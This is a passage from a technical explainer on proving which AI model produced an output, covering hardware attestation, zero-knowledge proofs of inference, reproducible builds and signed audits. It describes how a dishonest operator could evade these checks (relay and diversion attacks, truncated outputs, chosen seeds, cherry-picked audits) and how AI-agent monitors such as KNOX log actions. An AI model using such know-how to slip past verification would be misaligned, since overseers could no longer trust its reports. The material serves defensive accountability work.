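*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* had earlier found a related problem, diversion attacks, in Intel's version of attested TLS and in a draft standard. A diversion attack sends the client to a machine other than the one it meant to reach. If that machine is sound and runs the same approved software, the origin of the pump report is unaffected. But the attacker could steer the buyer to a machine that someone has already compromised.

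A successful relay would let the seller show the buyer an approved machine's evidence and then send its own text. Per-output signatures should prevent this as long as the signing key is secret and separate from the connection key. The seller could still read the answer in transit, but an altered answer would not match the response hash. AIR requires a separate key that the software uses only for receipts.

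### The cost in speed

Hardware attestation slows a large model very little, because the GPU works on unencrypted data inside its protected area. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting the data and instructions that pass between the CPU and the GPU. Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured the slowdown in *Mind the Trust Gap* by running models on an H100 with and without the protection.

| Model size | Test | Slowdown |
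|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4 to 16 requests at once | about 28.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | average over 1 to 128 requests at once | 22% |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 to 16 requests at once | about 4.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | average over 1 to 128 requests at once | 0.3% |

The slowdown shrinks as models grow because the GPU spends more time calculating for each exchange with the CPU. The slowdown increased significantly with 32 or more simultaneous requests. Biderman and colleagues conclude that it is negligible for models above 10 billion parameters, but they tested no models between 8 and 32 billion.

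These tests also do not cover setups with several GPUs, which the largest models need. Meta notes that the fast links between GPUs are unencrypted in the H100's generation, and that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips support encrypted links. Encrypting that traffic could add its own overhead.

Biderman and colleagues found that attestation took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, while encrypting the messages added only milliseconds. Repeating the full procedure for every answer would make a service noticeably slower, which is a good reason to have the chip attest to a signing key once and let the software sign the answers with it.

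### Systems built for privacy

Most of these systems exist to keep users' data private. Proof of a report's origin is a by-product.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for such a system, without describing a deployed service. The design aims to keep users' inputs and outputs confidential and to keep the model's weights from the company that hosts them. For the first aim, the paper treats user verification of the software as optional. Without that check, the system could still protect users' data, but they would have to trust the model's owner. In the pump case, the check would be the reason for using the system.

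The design allows for two kinds of AI chip. Some, like NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected area and can sign evidence. For chips that lack these features, the system has to extend the processor's TEE to include them. Supporting both kinds matters because not every AI company uses NVIDIA's chips. *FlashProve-Next* objects that hardware attestation ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

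Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is for customers who want to check a machine before sending it confidential data. Its measurements cover the firmware, operating system, inference software and GPU drivers, but Cohere does not list the model weights among them. Every response comes with an attestation certificate, which Cohere says confirms the policy, processor, GPU and software. Cohere does not mention the request or response. A certificate that confirmed only those items would not prove that the pump report it came with was produced by the machine.

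Among the largest providers, Meta wants to process WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Its system began with message summaries and writing suggestions, and *The Day the Provider* (2026) describes its extension to whole conversations with Meta's AI. Microsoft's Azure also has a confidential service, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes as running a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, with a public policy that specifies the approved model, software and system prompt.

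Privacy measures can help or hinder proof of origin. Meta sends requests through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address, so that the company cannot steer a particular person to a particular machine. This should also make it harder to treat an auditor better than a buyer. Meta's system also deliberately keeps no record of requests after a session ends, which protects users but leaves an investigator nothing to examine if a buyer later complains about a report.

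Some smaller services, such as Phala, do sign individual outputs. NEAR AI's *Private Chat FAQ* also describes a chat service that signs all messages with a key created inside the TEE, so users can verify where a response came from.

The main purpose of Bicakci's own proposal is to prove origin. In it, a public agency uses a model to help score grant applications, but keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle that links the original file, the cleaned-up text the model received, the model and scoring rules, the time and the result. An appeal board can then check that the agency used the declared rules and did not change the score afterwards. The software that cleans up the file runs outside the TEE, so the board would have to repeat that step to be sure nothing relevant was lost.

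### What a valid signature establishes

Suppose the pump report comes with an AIR receipt, and the buyer's software has checked both the receipt and the chip's attestation. If the chip is secure and the approved program works as its reviewers believe, the buyer can conclude that:

- A genuine TEE was running a program with the approved measurement.
- That program signed this request and this response together, and nobody has changed either since.
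- The response came from a model whose stored files have the stated hash, provided the approved program checks the files and signs only the model's output.
- The program created the receipt after the buyer sent the nonce, if the receipt contains one.

The receipt does not establish that:

- **The pump is good.** As Bicakci writes about grants, attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".
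- **The model ran at full precision.** The hash identifies the stored files, and the program could compress the weights after loading them. Only a review of the program would rule this out.
- **The GPU was in its protected mode.** AIR covers the processor alone, so the buyer needs separate evidence for the GPU.
- **The operator used particular sampling settings.** AIR records neither the temperature nor the random seed. Even if it did, the buyer generally could not confirm them by re-running the model, because GPU results vary slightly between runs.
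- **The model saw only the buyer's question.** Hidden instructions and selected documents can shape the answer unless the signature covers them too.
- **This was the only answer.** AIR numbers its receipts, but the count starts again whenever the program restarts, and a gap does not invalidate a receipt.
- **The report is recent, if someone else reads it later.** The nonce proves freshness only to the person who sent it. Later readers have to rely on the program's own clock.

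## How a zero-knowledge proof shows that a model produced an output

A buyer who relies on a hardware receipt has to trust the chip that signed it and the program running inside. A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust either, because the buyer's own computer checks the proof. However, in the best-documented systems of late 2026, proving an answer took roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as producing it.

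Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that the operator has to prove as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the model's weights, x the prompt, r a random seed that the operator did not choose, and y the output. F is the exact calculation that leads from the first three to the fourth. The operator proves the claim in four steps:

1. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, once per model.
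2. It replaces the model's usual arithmetic with equations over whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one right answer.
3. For each report, it proves that every matrix product and every other operation satisfies these equations.
4. Anyone who has the commitment, x, r and y checks the proof, without seeing the weights or running the model.

A zero-knowledge proof system has three properties. Completeness means an honest operator can produce a proof that the checker accepts. Soundness means an operator has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

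Some systems for proving inference, such as Sable, lack the third property. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable, in its current form, only for models whose weights are already public.

### Fixing the weights and the arithmetic

Proof systems commit the operator to the weights in a way that lets it reveal a single value computed from them and show that the value is correct. An ordinary hash would also fix the weights, but checking a calculation against it would require the whole file. Sable first encodes the weights in a longer form with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight changes at least about half of the encoded data. It then hashes the encoded data in pieces and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, which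 the operator publishes. Opening a modest number of random pieces is then enough to expose a false value.

If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that also keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a FlashProve commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, the operator needs a new one.

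The arithmetic must be specified exactly because a model's ordinary rounding errors vary from run to run. Sable uses 8-bit whole numbers in its matrix products and 24-bit whole numbers between those products. Like other proof systems, it works modulo a prime number p, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach p, as hours do on a clock.

A dishonest operator could exploit this wrapping. Modulo 7, for example, 15 and 1 count as the same number, so an operator could claim that 3 × 5 = 1 and satisfy the equation. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 537 million, which is uncomfortably close to p, and Solberg has to prove for every type of step that the numbers stay below p. Older systems such as zkLLM avoid the problem by using far larger primes, which makes each calculation slower.

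### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Fortunately, it is much easier to check a matrix product than to calculate it. Suppose the operator has multiplied A by B and claims that the result is C (a semicolon separates the rows):

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The buyer picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies both sides of AB = C by them:

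Br = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)

A(Br) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)

Cr = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The two results match, so C passes. If the operator had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (104, 239) and the check would have failed.

The operator must not know r in advance. If it did, it could replace the second row of C with 46 and 48 and still pass, since 46×2 + 48×3 is also 236. If the buyer picks r after seeing C, with each of its two numbers equally likely to be any value modulo p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

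For matrices this small, the check saves nothing, because it takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes 8. But for matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing the product by the ordinary method takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

### The sumcheck protocol

The buyer in this example needed to know all of B, which in a language model would contain secret weights. The sumcheck protocol avoids this. Take the bottom-right entry of C, which is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. The numbers from A fit the formula a(k) = 3 + k, and those from B fit b(k) = 6 + 2k, with k = 0 for the first product and k = 1 for the second. The operator sends the polynomial

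g(k) = a(k) × b(k) = 18 + 12k + 2k²

The buyer first confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. Then the buyer picks a random k, say 5, where g(5) = 128. To test whether g is genuine, the buyer needs only two more numbers, a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, whose product is also 128.

An operator that claimed a total of 51 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of k, so checking them at a random k would almost certainly expose the false one.

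The operator reveals b(5) by opening its commitment to the weights at that point, so the buyer doesn't need the rest of B. A zero-knowledge system also masks values like b(5), because an outsider with enough of them could solve for the weights. Since a(5) depends on the output of the model's previous layer, the operator proves that a(5) is correct in the same way, working backwards layer by layer from the report to the prompt.

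A real matrix product might add up 4,096 terms for each entry. k then has 12 binary digits, and the protocol handles one digit per round, so the buyer follows 12 short rounds instead of doing 4,096 multiplications. To cover all the entries of C at once, the buyer tests a random combination of them, much as in the check with r.

Exchanging messages with the buyer for every layer would be impractical, so the operator takes each "random" number from a hash of everything it has sent so far. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The operator cannot predict the number before it fixes its claim, and anyone can check the finished proof later. But a dishonest operator can keep changing its claim slightly until it gets a number that lets a false proof pass, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. *FlashProve-Next*, an independent researcher's project separate from Anthropic's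 FlashProve, accounts for 2⁶⁴ such attempts.

### Lookup tables for softmax

Some steps in a language model are not sums of products. Softmax, for instance, takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving proportions that add up to 1. Division is easy to prove by multiplying back and checking the remainder, but exponentials have no exact formula using only additions and multiplications.

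Proof systems handle them with a public table that lists the rounded exponential of every permitted score. The operator then has to prove that each pair of score and result that it used is a row in the table. Sable does this with a method called LogUp. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the values the operator looked up, t₁, t₂ and so on are the table's rows, and the operator says that it used row j a total of mⱼ times, the checker picks a random X and tests whether

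Σ 1/(X − vᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

Suppose the table contains 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the operator looked up 2, 2 and 8. Both sides then equal 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 8). If the operator had used 5, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5) with nothing on the right to match it, and the two sides would differ for almost every X. A relative of the sumcheck protocol adds up the fractions.

All of this happens modulo p, so a false value used exactly p times would disappear from the sum. This could happen because Sable performs about 700 billion lookups for a single text of 16,384 tokens, which is hundreds of times p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into batches smaller than p.

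*NANOZK* also uses lookup tables for softmax and other steps that are hard to prove, with no measurable loss of accuracy. It proves each of the model's layers separately, which keeps every proof small and lets several machines work in parallel. When proving every layer would take too much computation, it proves only the ones that matter most. This weakens the guarantee, because an operator that could predict the selection could skip work in the other layers without being detected.

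### How the cost has fallen

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for proving that a language model produced a given answer. It took less than 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Qu and colleagues report that this is 279 times faster than one system from 2024 and 185 times faster than another.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, and a proof that followed this process step by step would grow with the square of the text's length. DeepProve instead starts from the finished text and proves that it is the correct output. It proved 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, and checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

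In August 2026 the Israeli start-up Attestable announced much higher speeds on a much larger model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examined the company's technical post, which reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with checks that take well under a second. Calcalist's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* says the company aims to let AI developers, and eventually governments, prove to one another how they run their systems.

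FlashProve followed in November. It proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. The operator only has to prove the active part, which takes much less computation. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for 24 requests at a time, but only 17 for a single request.

| System | Date | Model | Hides the weights? | Proving speed | Source |
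|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | Yes | One run in under 25 seconds | Qu and colleagues |
| DeepProve | June 2026 | GPT-2 | Yes | 2.9 tokens a second | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve | June 2026 | Gemma 3 | Yes | 1.4 tokens a second | Gailly and colleagues |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 53 tokens a second (one text of 16,000 tokens) | noze |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 111 tokens a second (24 texts of 1,024 tokens) | Razzaq |
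| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | No | 41 tokens a second (one text of 16,384 tokens) | Solberg |

The trend is clear, but few of these figures can be compared exactly. zkGPT and DeepProve both proved GPT-2 inference, and Gailly and colleagues report that their system, DeepProve, is 20 to 60 times faster than the previous best. They also describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token, so the two systems did not prove the same computation. The later systems ran different models on different hardware.

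Attestable and Sable are the easiest to compare, since each proved one text of about 16,000 tokens on one graphics chip with a model of about 32 billion parameters. But the chips differ, and Sable does not hide the weights. noze also found that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurements. Attestable called the measurements "alpha results".

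The only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At Razzaq's figures, FlashProve would take about 9 seconds for the same task in a full batch, or 57 seconds for a single request. That is roughly 5,700 or 900 times faster, though part of the speed-up could come from better hardware.

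The ratios of proving time to running time are not fully comparable because they use different baselines. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of a fast commercial-style server running the same model. Sable's ratio is only 41 to 50, but Solberg measured it against Sable's own software for running the whole-number model, and a slower baseline gives a smaller ratio.

For the pump buyer, the delay may matter more than the price. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 US cents, which is trivial next to the price of an industrial pump, but the proof takes a minute and a half. FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, which would have to include the assistant's instructions, the documents about the pump and the report itself.

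Proof size also varies widely. FlashProve's proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Sable's is about 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens and takes 19 seconds. An operator can shrink a proof through recursion, which means proving that an earlier, longer proof passes its check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a DeepSeek model and gets proofs of constant size. Solberg plans a similar layer for Sable.

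### The whole-number model is a different model

A proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which does not always choose the same words as the original. Solberg found that, on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

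Such differences don't necessarily make the answers worse. When Solberg gave two newer Qwen3 models a broad knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But the differences prevent an operator from serving the original model and proving the whole-number one. Even if the two disagreed at only 1 percent of positions, with each position independent of the others, they would agree on every token of a 300-token report just 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power 300). The operator therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version, and any auditor should test that version too.

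*FlashProve-Next* takes a different approach and leaves the normal service unchanged. The operator records the model's actual calculations and commits to them. A hash then selects a random sample of steps, and the operator proves that each one is correct to within ordinary rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, a sample of k steps catches it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at one half and k at 105, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so an operator would be very unlikely to escape even with 2⁶⁴ attempts. But these default settings don't guarantee detection of an operator that fakes slightly less than half of the work, or replaces slightly less than half of the words, in every answer. Lowering σ to one tenth would make a proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

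These thresholds make sense against an operator that wants to save money, because running a cheaper model makes nearly all of the work bad. They are of little use against the pump seller, because changing "unreliable" to "reliable" affects one or two tokens and saves no computing. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly leaves such small changes to the text outside its guarantee. The project is also at an early stage, and its prover took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

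### Sampling, stopping and approval

A proof might also cover less of the answer than its buyer expects. Anthropic describes the goal as proving that the committed model produced each response. Solberg says FlashProve's default setting checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text, so the seller could have typed everything before it. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard than being the most likely choice. Solberg is describing a rival system, although the point concerns its stated rules and not its quality.

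A complete proof also has to include the random seed. Given the weights, the prompt and the seed, only one output is correct, so praise that an employee typed by hand would fail the check. TOPLOC's record of activations cannot rule out hand-typed text. Sable derives the seed from a nonce that the client sends. If the seller could choose the seed, it could try many and would have a valid proof for whichever answer it liked best.

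The proof also needs to cover where the report ends, because a seller could turn "The pump runs quietly, but its seals fail within a year" into an endorsement by cutting it off at the comma. Sable's proof covers the rule that decides when the model stops. According to Solberg, a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply in FlashProve.

Even a proof of the whole answer shows only that the operator used the weights it committed to. As with the registered hash in Meta's system, someone has to connect the commitment to a model that an auditor has examined. Anyone can do this for an open model by recomputing Sable's commitment, since the conversion to whole numbers always gives the same result, but only people with access to the weights can do it for a closed model.

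A buyer needs to know the input x to check a proof, but sellers often keep their system prompts secret. Zero-knowledge techniques can hide the prompt behind its own commitment, and could even prove that the operator followed a secret reporting rule, but the buyer would still not know the prompt's contents.

### Trust and cost compared with hardware

With a proof, the buyer doesn't have to trust a chip maker or worry about who has physical access to the server. The operator doesn't need particular chips, apart from whatever makes proving fast enough. The buyer still relies on the cryptography and the software that checks the proof.

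FlashProve and Sable use hash functions. Razzaq notes that Anthropic expects this approach to withstand quantum computers. zkLLM's short proofs use elliptic curves, as do the hardware receipts of several current services. Given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, hash-based proofs look safer for evidence that has to last for years.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast everyday checker on every test proof. Pogorelec points out that the paper, the Lean version and the running code could still differ, and that people have to compare them by hand. A mistake in the checker could make it accept false proofs. A mistake in the operator's software is less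 dangerous for the buyer, but it could leak the weights.

Hardware attestation is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. Biderman and colleagues found that it caused almost no slowdown for a model with 32 billion parameters, while Sable's proofs for a model that size took more than 40 times as long as running it. Hardware also handles long prompts at full speed, whereas the published proof systems stop at 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens. With proofs this slow, an operator could prove occasional important reports but not everything that a busy assistant writes.

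### Signing every report and proving a few

An operator can combine the two methods by having a TEE sign every report within moments and later proving a random sample of them. Proving a report costs 72 to 94 times as much as running the model, so proving one in a thousand would raise the operator's computing bill by 7 to 9 percent.

The operator must publish a list of all its receipts, for example as a single hash, before an outsider or a public source of randomness determines the sample. Otherwise the operator could be honest only in the reports it expects to have to prove. Each buyer must also confirm that their own receipt is on the list. The TEE has to run the whole-number model too, or honest reports would fail, and the operator has to store the prompts and seeds until the time for proofs has passed. This storage conflicts with the design of private services such as Meta's, which keep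 no such records.

If the operator cannot prove a report that the TEE signed, either something is wrong with the chip or the approved program, or the operator has lost its records. There should be a rule about lost records, since an operator would otherwise claim to have lost them whenever a proof was going to fail. *FlashProve-Next* proposes a public policy on refusals and a public log of outages.

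Random sampling works well against widespread cheating. If 1 percent of the signed reports are false, a sample of 300 includes at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Sampling protects a single buyer much less. If the seller has faked one report out of 100,000, a sample of 300 includes it only 0.3 percent of the time. A buyer with a large order at stake would do better with the right to demand a proof of their own report. Each proof costs a few cents, so the seller could hardly object to the cost.

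## Linking a certificate to the code and weights that run

Hardware receipts and zero-knowledge proofs both tie a report to a hash. The buyer's software can check that this hash matches the one on the certificate, but the hash does not describe the program or model behind it. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) writes that the buyer knows only that "something with this digest is running" inside the TEE.

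Engineers call the hash that a verifier expects to see the reference value. Four steps give it meaning in the pump case:

1. Someone reads the source code of the program that runs the model and confirms that it behaves properly, for example that it signs only the model's output.
2. Someone builds the program from that source code and gets the same measurement that the chip reports.
3. Someone tests the model and identifies it by the hash of its weights.
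4. An approver publishes a statement naming both hashes, and the buyer's software accepts only those.

Without the second step, a seller could publish harmless source code and run something else. That step applies only to code. Model weights are produced by training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, so the buyer depends on tests to learn how the model behaves.

### How often outsiders can rebuild the software

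In *They don't care about this* (September 2026), Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues reported how often the second step is possible in practice. They started with 232 projects from a public list of open-source software for Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. They added 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. After they removed inactive projects, products they could not buy directly and software that does not run in a TEE, 115 deployments remained.

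For each one, the team looked for source code and a reference value, either a published measurement or a released program to measure. They then built the software, compared the measurements, and asked the developers for help if something went wrong.

| Result | Deployments |
|---|---|
| In the sample | 115 |
| Source code and a reference value both available | 27 |
| The team could build it | 25 |
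| Measurement matched, using public instructions alone | 7 |
| Measurement matched, including cases where developers helped | 10 |

The other 88 lacked source code, a reference value or both, so nobody outside could attempt the comparison. Signal's service for finding contacts was among the seven that matched without help. Phala's blockchain software, which is separate from its AI service, was among those that never matched.

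The causes the team could identify were mostly mundane. One Microsoft program matched only when the team built it in a folder with the same name as the one Microsoft had used. Two others created a new security certificate during every build, which changed the measurement. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, contains a signature made with an undisclosed key, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. For 11 of the 17 failures, the developers did not reply and the cause remains unknown. A mismatch is therefore no evidence of tampering, but it leaves users relying on the developer's word.

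Build tools that fix the exact version of every input seem to help make deployments reproducible. Among the 84 non-academic deployments, three of the seven built with such tools (Nix, Bazel or Yocto) were reproducible, compared with about 5 percent of those whose project did not specify a build system.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software. They report that ten neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility, although in their detailed results eight gave it little or no priority and one called it a priority. One company had assigned an employee to work on reproducibility for five or six weeks. A developer who sells reproducible software said that customers find verification important until they learn what it involves, and then settle for a checkbox.

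The 91 percent failure rate is not an estimate for AI services, because 95 of the 115 deployments use SGX, while large models usually run in confidential virtual machines, such as those based on AMD's SEV-SNP (4 of 15 reproducible) and Intel's TDX (none of 3). The sample also includes 31 academic projects, none of them reproducible. Projects counted as active if their code had changed since January 2020, and half of the interviewed developers were academics. Still, any AI service that keeps its source code secret would automatically fail this test.

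### Reproducible builds, signed builds and public logs

The most direct remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce an identical program. Anyone can then repeat the build, so nobody has to trust the original builder. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains why this is hard for large programs. Build tools insert the current time, record folder names or finish parallel tasks in a different order, and a single component that varies makes the whole build unreproducible.

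A second remedy is to build the program inside a TEE. In the system that Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, developed, a small program in the TEE hashes the source code, runs the build in a separate sandbox and hashes the result. In simplified form, the TEE signs

Sign_TEE(M_builder, H(source), H(program))

where M_builder is the measurement of the build system itself. A verifier only has to check the signature and compare hashes. The prototype built LLVM Clang, a large compiler, without any changes to its source code.

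The verifier still needs a reference value for the build system. Arko and Asad's company, Confidential.ai, therefore makes its build tool, Kettle, reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source code and check its measurement. Kettle can then attest to builds of programs that are not reproducible themselves. The verifier still has to trust the chip. Arko and Asad also stress that their evidence shows where a program came from, not whether its code is safe. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof of the build instead, but Imamura considers such proofs impractical for work as heavy as a full software build.

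Imamura's own proposal is for sellers who keep their code secret. One TEE builds the program and signs a certificate containing the source code's hash and the program's measurement. Another runs automated checks on the source code and signs a certificate containing the code's hash and the results. If both certificates contain the same source hash and build settings, and the measurement matches the running program, the buyer knows, without seeing the code, that the checks were run on the running program's source code. The prototype ran a security scanner on Python scripts and covers only the production of certificates. Imamura warns that a developer could run many checks and show only the favourable ones, so buyers should specify in advance which check they require.

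Public logs cover the fourth step, approval. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues propose an append-only record of source releases, builds, reviews and deployed programs. The log combines the hashes of its entries into a single hash, much as Sable does for a model's weights, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of that hash can detect a change to an old entry. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) cites Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, as a precedent.

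A log makes the approval of each version public and lasting. It cannot stop someone from approving a bad version, but it helps outsiders find the problem later and hold the people who wrote or reviewed the code accountable. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) emphasises the need for this accountability. Meta uses a log at Cloudflare in this way for WhatsApp. Such a log lists approved versions but does not count how often anyone ran them.

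### Signing the test result

A TEE can also run the test of the model, so that the buyer does not have to trust whoever reports the score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer who will not share the weights and an auditor who will not share the test questions. Both send their material to the TEE in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test and signs

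Sign_TEE(H(model), H(test code), H(test data), score)

for publication in a log. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE checks the weights against the log and signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the score. The customer can conclude that the answer came from weights that achieved this score on this test.

The prototype was expensive because it ran on CPUs without a GPU. Running a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B on it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar CPU outside the TEE and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with their own TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

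Their protocol also lets a developer have a compressed copy audited and then serve the full model, so customers would receive the compressed copy's score with every answer. They argue that the audit is a valid approximation, but the prototype's results cast doubt on this. The compressed copy scored 51.4 percent on MMLU and the full-precision model scored 58.9 percent, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

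*Laminator* (2024) covers more of a model's history. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, lists the hashes in each of its four kinds of signed statement:

- **Data distribution:** the training data and the distribution of some attribute in it, such as a demographic group.
- **Training:** the training data, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished model.
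- **Evaluation:** the test data, the model and the score.
- **Inference:** the question, the model and the answer.

A verifier can link statements that share a hash. If the training, evaluation and inference statements all contain the same model hash, the buyer can trace an answer back to the data that produced the model. However, Laminator relies on SGX and handles only small classifiers.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models running in Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. It adds signed statements for fine-tuning, quantisation and whole chat sessions, and includes the GPU's attestation.

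Large datasets stay on an unprotected disk, and training reads their records in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a prime, which gives the same result whatever order the records are read in. It hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an attacker who swaps records will change the result.

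The table shows how much running time the signed statements add. The PAL\*M figures are shares of total running time.

| Statement | Laminator | PAL\*M, data in memory | PAL\*M, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | 0.36–2.05% | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Training | under 0.01–0.32% | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | not covered | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Evaluation (MMLU for PAL\*M) | under 0.01–0.35% | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |

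With Llama-3.1-8B, PAL\*M increased the time for a single answer from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because it hashed the entire model. In a session of 50 questions, the total time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. A service that hashes the weights once, when it loads them, can avoid most of this delay.

The verifier also needs reference values for the data. A signed statement might give a score of 90 percent on a dataset with a certain hash, but the buyer can confirm that the dataset is MMLU only if a trusted authority has published MMLU's hash. Otherwise the hash could belong to an easier test that the seller wrote.

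*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) attests to what an AI agent does instead of how it scored. For each request, KNOX creates a signed policy listing the expected tools, permitted system calls and relevant regulations. A monitor then allows or blocks each action, and KNOX signs a record of the actions and decisions. If the pump assistant were such an agent, a verifier could see whether it had looked up customer reviews as planned. Attestation added less than 1 percent to the running time. But a language model checks whether each action complies with the regulations, so "allowed" in the signed record means only that this model found no violation.

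### The grant pipeline as a worked example

Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications, published in April 2026, applies this chain to a pipeline that writes reports. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest that lists the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and the software that runs the model. It publishes the manifest in a transparency log, so the agency can't quietly change the definition of the approved pipeline later.

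Suppose an applicant appeals against a low score. The appeal board checks the signature and the report's hash, as with any receipt, and then uses the rest of the signed bundle to confirm that:

1. The measurement matches the manifest.
2. The original application has the hash recorded in the bundle.
3. The timestamp comes from a trusted service and is earlier than the appeal.

The board can also compare two applicants' bundles to confirm that the agency used the same scoring rules for both, even though the rules are secret. Publishing a plain hash of short rules could let an applicant discover them by guessing likely wordings and hashing each one. A cryptographic commitment would prevent this.

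The manifest shows which pipeline the agency approved, but not that anyone tested it. Bicakci leaves testing to separate model audits and bias analyses, and a human panel makes the final funding decision. If the agency maintains the manifest, it is approving its own pipeline, so Bicakci prefers that a regulator, standards body or consortium maintain it. The paper describes a design but reports no measurements, so the design's cost and reliability are unknown.

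### When the test and the real questions differ

"Certified" may mean much less than a buyer assumes. Imamura interprets an audit result as "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results". Unlike a formal proof about a program, which can cover every input, a test of a language model covers only the questions it contains. In PAL\*M, the evaluation statement identifies the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It does not cover the pump seller's system prompt or the documents the model reads about the pump.

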